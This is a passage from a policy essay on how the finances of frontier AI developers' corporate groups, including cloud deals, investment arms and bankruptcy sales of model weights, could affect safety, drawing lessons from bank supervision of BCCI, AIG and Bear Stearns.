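| How long $500 million would last | 10 years | About 17 months |

In either case the cloud company gets $400 million back as sales within a year. If the service costs $240 million to provide, the company makes a profit of $160 million. If Labs failed at the end of the year, the cloud company would lose its $500 million stake but keep that profit, for a net loss of $340 million. The FTC staff thought one aim of such commitments might be to reduce a possible loss in this way.

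This arrangement is not improper in itself, since the labs needed computing power and received it. But the cloud company's sales have grown partly because of its own investment, and a lender who treated all of those sales as independent demand might finance more data centres than customers will want.

If revenue stays flat, Labs must find savings outside its cloud bill, which it cannot reduce. Even cutting all $250 million of its other costs would leave it $100 million short. The cloud company's shares in Labs would also lose value just as Labs became unable to pay its bill. If the cloud company borrowed to build the data centre, it would still owe that money.

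The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls this pattern "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's review of 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors had put in about $300 billion of equity alongside $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. About $320 billion of the debt sits with the companies receiving the money, according to Stan, and a handful of those companies hold most of the financing and have made most of the promises.

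### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic's commitments grew quickly while it was preparing to go public. A draft prospectus in September listed $518 billion for computing power, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). By November, The Tech Portal counted $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, slightly below the $900.9 billion total mentioned earlier. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months.

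OpenAI's figures come mostly from leaks and investor presentations. According to Stan (2026), OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026, but a July presentation put it at $856 billion (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn*). The target is a plan, and OpenAI may not have signed contracts for all of it.

| | Anthropic (securities filing) | OpenAI (press reports, unaudited) |
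|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $895.4 billion committed | $856 billion planned |
| Cash at the end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

Quarterly figures in a securities filing are normally unaudited as well, but a company's directors can be liable for errors in a prospectus. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the lower figure for OpenAI's loss. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) gives the higher one, which includes the cost of paying staff in shares. That probably explains the difference.

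OpenAI is also using up cash faster than it expected. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, roughly 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue reached only half that and costs stayed the same, the 2027 shortfall would be about $92 billion. Costs would probably fall somewhat, though, because OpenAI would need fewer chips to serve fewer customers.

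This does not mean that either company is about to fail. OpenAI's reported cash would cover its forecast spending through 2027. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Adding this and the suppliers' $26 billion to its September cash gives about $237 billion, more than three times what it owes within the year. Anthropic depends on revenue growth to meet the rest of its commitments. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next twelve months alone.

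The warnings from financial authorities concern the wider economy. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank described AI financing in November as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress more likely to spread. The Bank also found that falls in technology shares had so far done little damage to other markets. The IMF had judged in April that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently", but by October it listed an AI-driven market correction among its three main risks.

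### Would investors let a developer fail?

Someone sceptical of group review could accept all these figures and still say that the developers brought the strain on themselves, since Anthropic signed its contracts voluntarily. The sceptic could add that Anthropic's largest suppliers have good reason to tolerate a late payment. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and those shares would lose value if they ruined the company.

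This is a good argument while the shares are valuable, but it weakens as they fall, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to need patience. Some of the companies waiting for payment are also not Anthropic's shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lenders behind the remaining $6 billion have no obvious reason to care whether Anthropic finishes its safety tests before it makes its lease payments.

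The objection is also weaker inside a corporate group, because a parent can strain a developer's finances without its agreement. Parent could order Labs to lend money to Ventures, or stop paying for Labs' losses. Bank supervisors have long dealt with parents that support or drain their subsidiaries. xAI depends on SpaceX for this kind of support, and SpaceX recently arranged $32 billion of debt to fund access to chips, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

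### Whether strain weakens safety commitments

According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The prospectus also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings describe what could happen and are not evidence that it has.

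In one well-known case, OpenAI reportedly broke a promise about safety resources. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI was short of chips at the time, but it was not close to bankruptcy. The case suggests that safety work can lose out when a resource is scarce, but it doesn't show how a shortage of money would affect it.

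Research on other industries is more direct. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, and that this pattern was stronger among smaller airlines. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that workers suffered more injuries at companies with more debt and less cash. Airlines and factories have routine maintenance and training that managers can put off for a few months without anyone outside noticing. AI developers have similar tasks, such as patching servers and watching for intruders, so the comparison seems reasonable for security. It is weaker for the decision whether to release a dangerous model, because a company's top leaders make that decision and it comes up rarely.

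On these invented figures, financial strain would probably affect some commitments more than others. Labs spends $50 million a year on safety testing and security. Cutting all of it would close only a seventh of the $350 million gap and would alarm customers. But if its next model would earn $25 million a month, delaying it three months for further testing would cost $75 million. If Labs were desperate, it would gain more by keeping its safety staff and overruling them. A reviewer who checked only that the safety budget was intact would miss this.

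Anthropic's actual safety share is similarly small. In a sample week in July 2026, it used 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety, according to The Indian Express. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic did not disclose how much money it spends on safety research.

The best evidence against blaming related companies is Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The explanation for the change was competition from other developers, and it did not blame affiliates or investors. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of Anthropic's later prospectus, the company will slow down if the whole industry does, but not alone.

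Competition and money are hard to separate, because a developer that falls behind loses customers, and customers pay for the data centres. But this would also apply to a developer with no affiliates. Group review therefore could not have removed the pressure that Anthropic described, though a rule that made every developer pause under the same conditions might have.

### What a developer's own books leave out

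A competent review of Labs would reveal much about its finances, because Labs has the cloud contract, knows when each payment is due, and can count its cash. Outsiders could learn most of what they needed to know about the size of Anthropic's commitments from its prospectus, without anyone examining Amazon or Google. Examining the developer alone will often be enough to detect financial strain.

Its causes are harder to see in Labs' accounts, which would not show that Compute was about to miss a loan repayment or that Parent's directors had discussed closing Labs. The accounts might show a guarantee from Parent, but not whether Parent could afford to honour it. Even the parent's accounts may need careful reading, because SpaceX's $32 billion deal is a type that companies use to keep debt off their own balance sheets.

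The relevant information can be scattered. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors found the details of the chip-leasing company's debt spread across four other companies' filings. CoreWeave, another supplier, announced a deal with Anthropic that the press valued at $6.8 billion, but none of CoreWeave's securities filings mention it. Cape Fear Advisors has no legal powers and assembled all this from public documents, so officials could already do the same for listed companies. They would need new powers mainly for private companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and for unpublished plans.

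Financial disclosures can also go out of date quickly. In February OpenAI expected to use up about $25 billion of cash in 2026, according to Fakti.bg. By December the estimate was $45 billion. A reviewer who relied on an annual filing would have had badly outdated figures by the autumn. Even Anthropic's public prospectus in October lacked full results for the quarter that ended in September, which Mowshowitz attributes to the time needed to prepare them properly.

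Some signs of financial trouble appear before a company's accounts show it. A lab might learn in March that a data centre will open six months late, and the missed milestone might block a loan in June. Investors' reluctance is another early sign. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Fakti.bg's account of Financial Times reporting. A reviewer who received such news monthly could probably see serious trouble a few months ahead, unless the trouble began with a sudden market crash.

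It is less clear what the reviewer could do with the warning. The reviewer cannot make customers buy more, but could ask Labs to show that it had set aside enough money to guard its weights for a year, or could look harder at a release that Labs had suddenly brought forward. These modest steps would help only if the reviewer had the authority to insist on them. Acting is also risky, because lenders might withdraw if they heard that officials were worried, or might take official attention as a hint of government support.

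Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, for now, one of the main tasks of AI regulation is to reduce uncertainty about the risks before clearly dangerous systems appear. On that view, collecting financial information has some value even if officials rarely act on it, since nobody yet knows how closely money and safety are connected in AI companies. The argument supports asking for the information but would not justify telling investors how much to lend.

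### Conflicts of interest in investment arms

An investment arm can affect safety even when the group is rich, because it may profit from a decision that the developer's safety staff should make. Suppose Ventures owns 10% of a start-up that writes software with Labs' models. If the start-up gets the next model a month before its rivals, its value rises by $100 million, and Ventures gains $10 million. Parent then has a reason to want the start-up to get the model before Labs finishes testing it.

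The OpenAI Startup Fund shows that such arrangements exist and that their ownership can be confusing. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 and offered the start-ups it chose money and early access to future OpenAI systems. The fund looked like OpenAI's investment arm, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no financial interest in it. In March of that year, control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, according to a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

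A chart of OpenAI's subsidiaries would have omitted the fund, since OpenAI did not own it. A list of affiliates would have included it only if Altman counted as controlling OpenAI too. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask OpenAI which funds received early access to its models and who owned them. The episode is not evidence that anyone compromised safety.

Executives' personal holdings raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the head of Labs owned shares in the start-up, she might honestly believe that early access was safe and still be the wrong person to decide. Companies already have rules for such conflicts, such as disclosure to the board and leaving the room for the vote, and these may well be enough in most cases. But the rules are meant to protect shareholders, who might approve early access that made money for everyone in the group while exposing outsiders to an untested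 model. A short register of holdings in the developer's customers and suppliers would let a reviewer check for conflicts without examining every executive's finances.

A group can also use a model itself to trade. Suppose Ventures earns $1 million each trading day using a model that Labs has not released. Suspending the model for two weeks (ten trading days), perhaps to investigate strange behaviour, would cost $10 million. Ventures would also want as few people as possible to know about the model, which would mean fewer outside tests. To trade quickly, the model might need access to accounts and permission to place orders without a person approving each one.

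The same motive would also give criminals fewer chances to misuse the model, because a fund that profits from keeping it secret would not want the public to have it. The danger would come from what the model did inside the group. DeepSeek is the obvious developer to ask about this because of its link to the hedge fund High-Flyer, though the link alone does not show that the fund trades with unreleased DeepSeek models.

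Finally, an investment arm can lose money. Realtid's *IMF* reports that the IMF's October report used the hedge fund Situational Awareness as an example. The fund had borrowed heavily to make concentrated bets on AI companies, and losses in July led to demands for more collateral and forced it to sell. The article does not describe the fund as any developer's affiliate. But suppose Ventures did the same, investing $50 million of its own money and $100 million of borrowed money in AI shares. A 20% fall would lose it $30 million, or 60% of its own money, and its lenders would want more collateral. Parent might then turn to Labs for cash when falling AI shares had also made it harder for Labs to raise money.

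Most investment arms pose little danger. A fund that owns shares in unrelated companies, borrows little and gets no special access to models has almost no way to affect safety. A reviewer could confirm those facts with a few questions and end the review there.

### Financial strength and caution

A financially sound developer can afford to delay a release, but it may not want to. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the public offering that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" and that the company would not bend to business pressure. He may be right, and a company with $237 billion is better placed to wait than one with two months' cash. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, within weeks of his call for the industry to slow down. Whether or not that release was safe, large reserves had not stopped Anthropic from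 keeping up with its rivals.

A parent's wealth can increase the risk if the person in charge is reckless. A parent with large profits elsewhere can pay for a bigger training run than the developer could finance alone. It can also replace managers who object, and a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would barely affect it. If Parent ordered Labs to release a model before testing was complete, a check on Parent's finances would not reveal the problem.

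A developer that is running out of money may become less dangerous in one respect, because it cannot afford to train a more capable model. Its customers might also leave before it could rush one out. But it still has its existing models, and it may lose the engineers who know how to protect them. A reviewer who used financial health as a measure of safety would therefore overestimate the safety of some developers and underestimate that of others. It makes more sense to ask whether money is available to keep a particular promise, such as guarding the weights for another year, and who can withdraw that money.

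### Model weights in a bankruptcy

If Labs went bankrupt in the United States, its managers or a court-appointed trustee could sell its assets with the court's approval. Their main task would be to get as much as possible for the creditors. The weights would be among the most valuable assets, and a buyer could take them on a few disks.

The buyer in such a sale might not be bound by Labs' safety promises. Buyers can often take an asset free of claims against the seller, and a promise that Labs published on its website would probably not bind the buyer anyway. SB 53 might not apply either, because a company that bought finished weights and only ran them could argue that it was not a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would largely close this gap, since it also covers a model's owners.

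When a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal information in a way that its privacy policy did not allow, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this in 2025, and a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business and promised to honour its privacy policies. Bankruptcy law has no equivalent rule for model weights, so a judge could hear from safety officials but would not have to appoint anyone to examine whether a bidder could keep the weights secure.

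A bankrupt developer would still have to obey the law. The freeze that protects it from creditors does not generally stop officials from enforcing safety rules, and the government can block some sales to foreign buyers. A large investor would also quite likely buy a well-known developer whole, with its staff and security systems, before it went bankrupt. The risk of a careless sale is probably greatest for a smaller developer whose model weights are still dangerous but whose business nobody wants to buy.

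The cloud company might bid in such a sale. It already stores some of Labs' weights, owns a fifth of the shares, and would be owed money under the contract. If Labs had also pledged the weights to it as security for that debt, the cloud company could normally bid what it was owed instead of cash, which would give it an advantage over other buyers. It might be the safest owner available, or it might want the model for a laboratory of its own. Years before any bankruptcy, officials could find out whether such a pledge existed by asking Labs one question about its loan agreements.

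## What supervision of bank and insurance groups has shown

Bank supervisors have long had to ask which companies in a group can draw on the others' money. At first they mostly considered this for the bank alone. They moved to supervising the whole group, which is called consolidated supervision, largely because of expensive failures. The official reports on those failures are the best record of what supervisors miss when they examine only one company. The reports also describe what supervisors missed, or saw but did not act on, when they did examine the whole group.

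### BCCI and the missing home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, a second legal home in the Cayman Islands and its working headquarters in London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the bank, explains how this left no regulator supervising the whole group. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore another country's responsibility. BCCI also divided its books between two auditors, so neither saw all of them.

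In the 1970s, a young man with little money of his own and BCCI's backing applied to buy a New York bank. John Heimann, then New York's chief bank regulator, found that BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts. He decided that its true condition was impossible to determine and stopped the application. He didn't need power over anyone in Luxembourg, and had none, because he treated the opacity of BCCI's structure as a sufficient reason to refuse.

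The Federal Reserve was more trusting in 1981, when it approved the takeover of a Washington-area banking group, later called First American, after the buyers assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing them. The assurances were false, and BCCI had made huge loans secured by the shares. A register of owners like the one New York will require from AI developers would have included the buyers but not BCCI, unless it also had to include the buyers' lenders.

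In the spring of 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about heavy losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank tried to keep BCCI open. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family were the majority shareholders, and it tentatively agreed to a plan to split the group into three banks in three jurisdictions. Regulators didn't shut BCCI down until July 1991, when the auditors couldn't tell how far the fraud went and a New York prosecutor was close to an indictment. The lack of a group supervisor explains why the fraud was hard to see, but not why officials waited through the last fifteen months, when they already knew a good deal about it.

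Congress responded later that year with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. A foreign bank now needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open an American branch, and the Federal Reserve must normally find that authorities in the bank's home country supervise the whole group. The European Union added a rule in 1995 requiring a bank to have its head office in the country where it is registered. In effect, lawmakers turned Heimann's reason for refusing into a general condition of entry.

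BCCI's founder designed its structure to evade regulators, according to *The BCCI Affair*, the summary of the same Senate report. An AI group could become similarly hard to supervise without intending to. Officials in New York might know its owners and export officials its overseas data centres, while no regulator had read the contracts linking the owners to the data centres.

### AIG and the small savings bank

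American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. State and foreign regulators supervised its insurance companies. Because AIG owned a savings bank, a federal agency called the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the parent. The savings bank held $1.1 billion, roughly a thousandth of the group's assets. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the agency's main legal task was to stop the parent from harming the savings bank. Protecting the parent from its own mistakes came second, and the agency had no authority to protect the wider economy from the parent.

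AIG's trouble came mainly from a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if particular loans or bonds fail. AIG, which then had the highest possible credit rating, guaranteed all of the subsidiary's debts, so customers trusted the subsidiary's promises as much as AIG's own. By the end of 2005 the subsidiary had made $80 billion of these commitments, many of them tied to risky American mortgages. The contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the mortgage investments lost value or its credit rating fell. Both happened, and in September 2008 AIG ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion on September 16, and the government's total support eventually reached $182 billion.

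OTS began reviewing the subsidiary's business in 2004. In March 2006 it told AIG's board that stress testing and documentation were weak, and in 2007 it recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its financial models. In March 2008 it lowered the group's rating and, in a letter quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), criticized AIG's oversight of the subsidiary for lacking "critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity".

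By then the warning could do little good. The subsidiary had sold most of the swaps between 2003 and 2005 and stopped selling them in December 2005, but it still had to honour the existing contracts. Until June 2007 its models showed only a remote chance of loss, even in the worst case. To object sooner, a supervisor would have had to distrust models whose assumptions the rating agencies and AIG's auditor had generally accepted.

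OTS did protect the savings bank. In September 2008 it barred the bank from dealing with its affiliates without the agency's knowledge and consent, and restricted what the bank could pay out. Two years later the bank was still open under OTS supervision. A safety regulator with a similarly narrow mandate might protect Labs, the invented developer, from its parent but be unable to respond if Ventures, the group's fund, did something dangerous with a copy of the model.

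AIG's regulated insurance companies contributed to its downfall, as did its unregulated affiliate, Financial Products. The insurers lent out bonds in return for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage securities that would take years to pay off, although the borrowers could ask for their cash back every two weeks on average. This programme reached $90 billion, nearly the size of the Financial Products business, and the insurers' own regulators had approved the agreements behind it. The group therefore faced two sets of creditors demanding cash at once. OTS rated the whole group's liquidity when it examined the parent, so it was supposed to check whether AIG could pay both, but it did not get AIG to reduce either risk in time.

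The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS, moved its parent companies to the Federal Reserve and brought most swaps under regulation. It also created a council that can place a large non-bank group under Federal Reserve supervision. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), by the bailout programme's watchdog, pointed out that AIG's non-insurance financial business had by then gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator. The council did not designate AIG until 2013, and released it in 2017. State insurance commissioners meanwhile kept their existing protections around each insurer but changed their model law so that insurers must also report risks elsewhere in the group that could hurt them.

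### A voluntary programme for investment banks

Until 2004 no American agency supervised the parent companies of the big independent investment banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated only their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities. European law could then have restricted the firms' business in Europe unless an American agency supervised each group as a whole. The SEC therefore offered to let a firm calculate its broker-dealer's required capital by a more favourable method, based on mathematical models, if the firm let the SEC examine its parent and unregulated affiliates. Five firms that had no other group supervisor accepted, including Bear Stearns.

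Bear Stearns collapsed in one week in March 2008 and sold itself to JP Morgan with the Federal Reserve's support. It had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The liquidity test measured whether a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans. But lenders also refused to lend against good collateral, which the test had not allowed for.

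The inspector general also listed warnings on which SEC staff did not act. The staff knew that Bear Stearns had more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were short of staff and worked so closely with the traders that their independence was doubtful. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them. The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns failed, and so did not claim that better supervision would have saved it.

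Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed the programme's design. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he wrote in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), adding that firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme. He ended it. By then, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had obtained approval to become bank holding companies, which put them under compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve. The Dodd-Frank Act later made that supervision harder to leave by keeping large bank holding companies that had taken bailout money under the Federal Reserve even if they gave up their banks.

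Cox was probably right that staff are reluctant to press a firm that can leave the programme. But this is only part of the explanation, because Bear Stearns would have passed the same tests in a compulsory programme. The SEC's bargain was also partly to blame, since it gained a view of the whole group by relaxing a capital rule for the part it already regulated. The federal agreements to test AI models before release are voluntary too, and an official who wanted to see a developer's parent and affiliates might be tempted to offer lighter safety duties in return. The Bear Stearns case is a reason to refuse that trade unless the official also gains the power to act on what the group discloses.

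### Limits on what a bank may do for its affiliates

Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act are the main American rules on dealings between a bank and the rest of its group. Section 23A dates from 1933 and Section 23B from 1987, before any of these failures. Congress extended both to savings banks in 1989.

Under Section 23A, a bank's loans to any one affiliate, plus its guarantees for that affiliate, its purchases of the affiliate's assets and a few similar dealings, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, which is roughly what its owners have invested plus the profits they have left in the bank. The limit for all affiliates together is 20%. A bank with $10 billion of capital and surplus could lend $1 billion to a sister investment fund and another $1 billion to a sister leasing company, and would then have reached the 20% limit. Most such loans also need collateral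 worth between 100% and 130% of the loan, and the bank may not buy an affiliate's bad loans.

Section 23B requires a bank to deal with affiliates on terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company. If outside firms charge $10 million to run its computers, the bank may not pay a sister company $12 million for the same service. Payments for services come under 23B but don't count towards the caps in 23A. Neither section restricts help that affiliates give the bank, since their purpose is to protect the bank and the fund that insures its depositors.

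These rules would have limited one of the dangers in the invented group. Suppose Labs has capital of $200 million, and Parent tells it to lend Ventures the $50 million that Labs had set aside for safety testing and security. A 10% cap would allow a loan of only $20 million. The cap is easy to apply, and nobody has to prove that Parent meant harm.

It would do much less for model weights. If Labs gave Ventures a licensed copy, Labs would still have its own copy and would have lent nothing, so the transfer would probably fall outside a cap modelled on 23A. A rule like 23B would make Ventures pay a fair price, but that would not make its servers harder to break into. A restriction on moving weights would need its own condition, such as equal security at the receiving company. Payments for compute, the largest cost for many developers, would only have to be on fair terms, and a fair price can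 be hard to determine when few suppliers have enough chips.

### Making the parent support the bank

The other main American rule, set out in the Federal Reserve's 1987 policy statement *Unsound Banking Practices*, requires a parent to "stand ready to use available resources" to give its banks capital when they are under stress. Supervisors call this acting as a source of strength.

The Federal Reserve found it difficult to make holding companies support their failing banks, as Ashcraft (2004) recounts in *Are Bank Holding Companies a Source of Strength to Their Banking Subsidiaries?* In 1987 it ordered Hawkeye Bancorp to put capital into a failing bank. Hawkeye refused, and the bank failed. The next year the Federal Reserve pressed MCorp, a Texas group, to spend $400 million of its non-bank assets on 20 failing banks. A federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve had no authority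 to force MCorp to do this, and the Supreme Court later decided the case on jurisdictional grounds without settling that question.

Congress took a different approach in 1989, when it let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, charge its losses on one bank to that bank's sister banks. Under this "cross-guarantee", a parent that abandons one bank may lose the others. A 1991 law added that when a bank falls short of capital, its parent must guarantee the bank's recovery plan. The guarantee is limited to 5% of the bank's assets or the amount needed to restore its capital, whichever is less, so for a bank with $40 billion of assets it could cost the parent up to $2 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act later wrote a parent's general duty to support its banks into statute, though Mayer, in *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically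 Important Banks*, argues that for failing groups, regulators have approved plans that fall short of this duty.

The cross-guarantee can make a solvent company insolvent. Maine National Bank had a net worth of about $65 million when the FDIC charged it for the failure of its much larger sister, Bank of New England, and the charge made it insolvent. Its parent's bankruptcy estate sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the charge. The caps in section 23A protect a bank from its affiliates' problems, whereas the cross-guarantee is designed to make banks share the cost of a sister bank's failure. A regulator who adapted both rules for AI would have to decide which companies to protect and which to charge for an affiliate's failure.

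For AI, a duty of support would work best where a rich parent company owns the developer. SpaceX could keep paying for the security of xAI's weights if xAI lost its income. Anthropic has no parent to which the duty could apply. OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation above it, but much of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which would lose value just when OpenAI needed help. The rule would also have to specify what the support is for, because a parent told simply to support its developer could comply by paying for a larger training run.

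### Two studies of whether any of this works

Ashcraft tested whether belonging to a group makes a bank safer. He used annual data on all insured commercial banks in the United States from 1986 to 1999, along with examiners' confidential ratings of them. He called a bank distressed if its rating was 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale where 1 is best. He compared banks in groups that owned several banks with all the others, allowing for differences in size, capital and loans.

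About 20% of distressed banks received new capital in a given year, and those in multi-bank groups were about 8 percentage points more likely to receive it than the others. On average, 6.5% of healthy banks became distressed within two years, and belonging to a multi-bank group lowered that chance by 1.44 percentage points. The journal version of *Are Bank Holding Companies a Source of Strength to Their Banking Subsidiaries?* (Ashcraft, 2008) adds that distressed banks in groups were less likely to fail over the following year.

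Before the 1989 cross-guarantee law, distressed banks in groups were already somewhat more likely to get capital than other banks, but they began to recover measurably faster only after 1989. Because the banking crisis affected both kinds of bank, Ashcraft compared the change among group banks with the change among the rest. He concluded that regulation produced much of the benefit.

That comparison assumes that nothing else after 1989 helped group banks in particular. Groups might also buy better banks, so Ashcraft followed individual banks that joined a group during the period. The effect on capital injections was larger than before. But he could not rule out every hidden difference, and the 1991 law on parents' guarantees falls within his later period, so the cross-guarantee may not explain the whole effect.

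For AI, the study's comparison group matters more than its effect sizes. Ashcraft grouped banks whose parent owned only one bank with stand-alone banks, and found that banks in multi-bank groups were safer than either. Alphabet and SpaceX each own one frontier developer, so their closest counterparts in his data are the parents that owned a single bank, for which he found no such advantage. The cross-guarantee works by threatening a parent's other banks, and an AI group usually has no second developer to threaten. A regulator could threaten other subsidiaries instead, but the study does not show how a parent would respond.

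The other study, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), tests whether banks are less risky when supervisors spend more time on them. A simple comparison would mislead, because supervisors spend the most time on large and risky banks. The study therefore uses the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. The largest banking groups in each district get extra attention, even if they would be only mid-sized in another district. A summary in Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that the top five in each district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than groups of similar size outside the top five.

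*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016 working paper, later revised) matched each district's top-ranked groups with similar groups that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked groups, which were supervised more closely, had a 15% to 25% smaller share of their lending in bad loans. If a matched group had 2% of its loans in trouble, the closely supervised one would have had between 1.5% and 1.7%. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which reduced a group's risk as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would have. The closely supervised groups were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

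The study by Hirtle and colleagues is the best evidence that supervision, as distinct from rules, reduces risk, but it does not show how. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, which would be encouraging for safety staff at AI developers, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that the leading groups in a district may differ in ways the matching missed, such as facing weaker competition. They measured signs of risk instead of failures because large banks rarely fail.

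The study compares more supervision with less, so it cannot show what would happen when an industry is supervised for the first time. It also does not separate the hours supervisors spent on banks from the hours they spent on the banks' affiliates. Someone who wants to extend AI oversight to affiliates can cite it as evidence for close supervision, but not for supervising companies other than the developer.

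### What banks have that AI developers lack

Both studies depend on numbers that supervisors have collected for decades. A bank's capital is an amount of money, a bad loan is one on which the borrower has stopped paying, and thousands of banks report both in the same format. Supervisors argue over how to measure capital, but they agree that more of it absorbs more losses. AI safety has no comparable measure. A developer can count the tests it ran or the attacks it blocked, but there is no agreed unit of safety and no long record of losses to show how much is enough. This makes it hard to set a limit such as a 10% cap, which has to be a percentage of some measured quantity. A cap on a loan to Ventures can be a percentage of Labs' capital, but no one knows what quantity to use for dangerous capabilities or model weights.

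Deposit insurance also distinguishes banks from AI developers. The FDIC pays when a bank fails, so it has a reason to examine affiliates that could take money out of the bank. Banks need the insurance to attract depositors, and they accept intrusive conditions to keep it. No public fund repays the victims of an AI accident, and developers can operate without a government guarantee. The case for supervising developers therefore has to rest on harm to outsiders, and the regulator would need powers granted by statute. A bank supervisor can rely partly on banks' willingness to accept conditions in exchange for insurance.

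Wills draws the opposite lesson from the lack of a measure. If officials don't yet know what to require, he argues, fixed rules will probably be wrong or soon out of date. He would have officials start with informal advice and require delays or changes if they find something serious. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other approach can work and where the aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Other advocates add that companies learn to satisfy any predictable reporting requirement, and that a supervisor who may ask anything is harder to game.

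The bank failures give this argument some support. Bear Stearns passed its numerical tests, and AIG's models were reassuring until mid-2007. A supervisor who could examine only those figures would have had no reason to worry, but one who could ask why the risk managers sat beside the traders might have found several reasons.

But the same failures also support the opposite reading, which is at least as strong for AI. The officials in all three cases had discretion and used much of it to wait. The Bank of England decided to prop up BCCI, OTS criticised AIG for two years before lowering its rating, and SEC staff watched Bear Stearns exceed its own limits. Outsiders could establish this afterwards because they had figures to compare with the officials' conduct. The SEC Office of Inspector General could point to a mortgage limit that Bear Stearns had set and broken. An inspector reviewing an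 AI supervisor might find only that an official had looked at a model's test results and felt comfortable. If no accident followed, neither the inspector nor the public could tell whether the official had judged well or been lucky.

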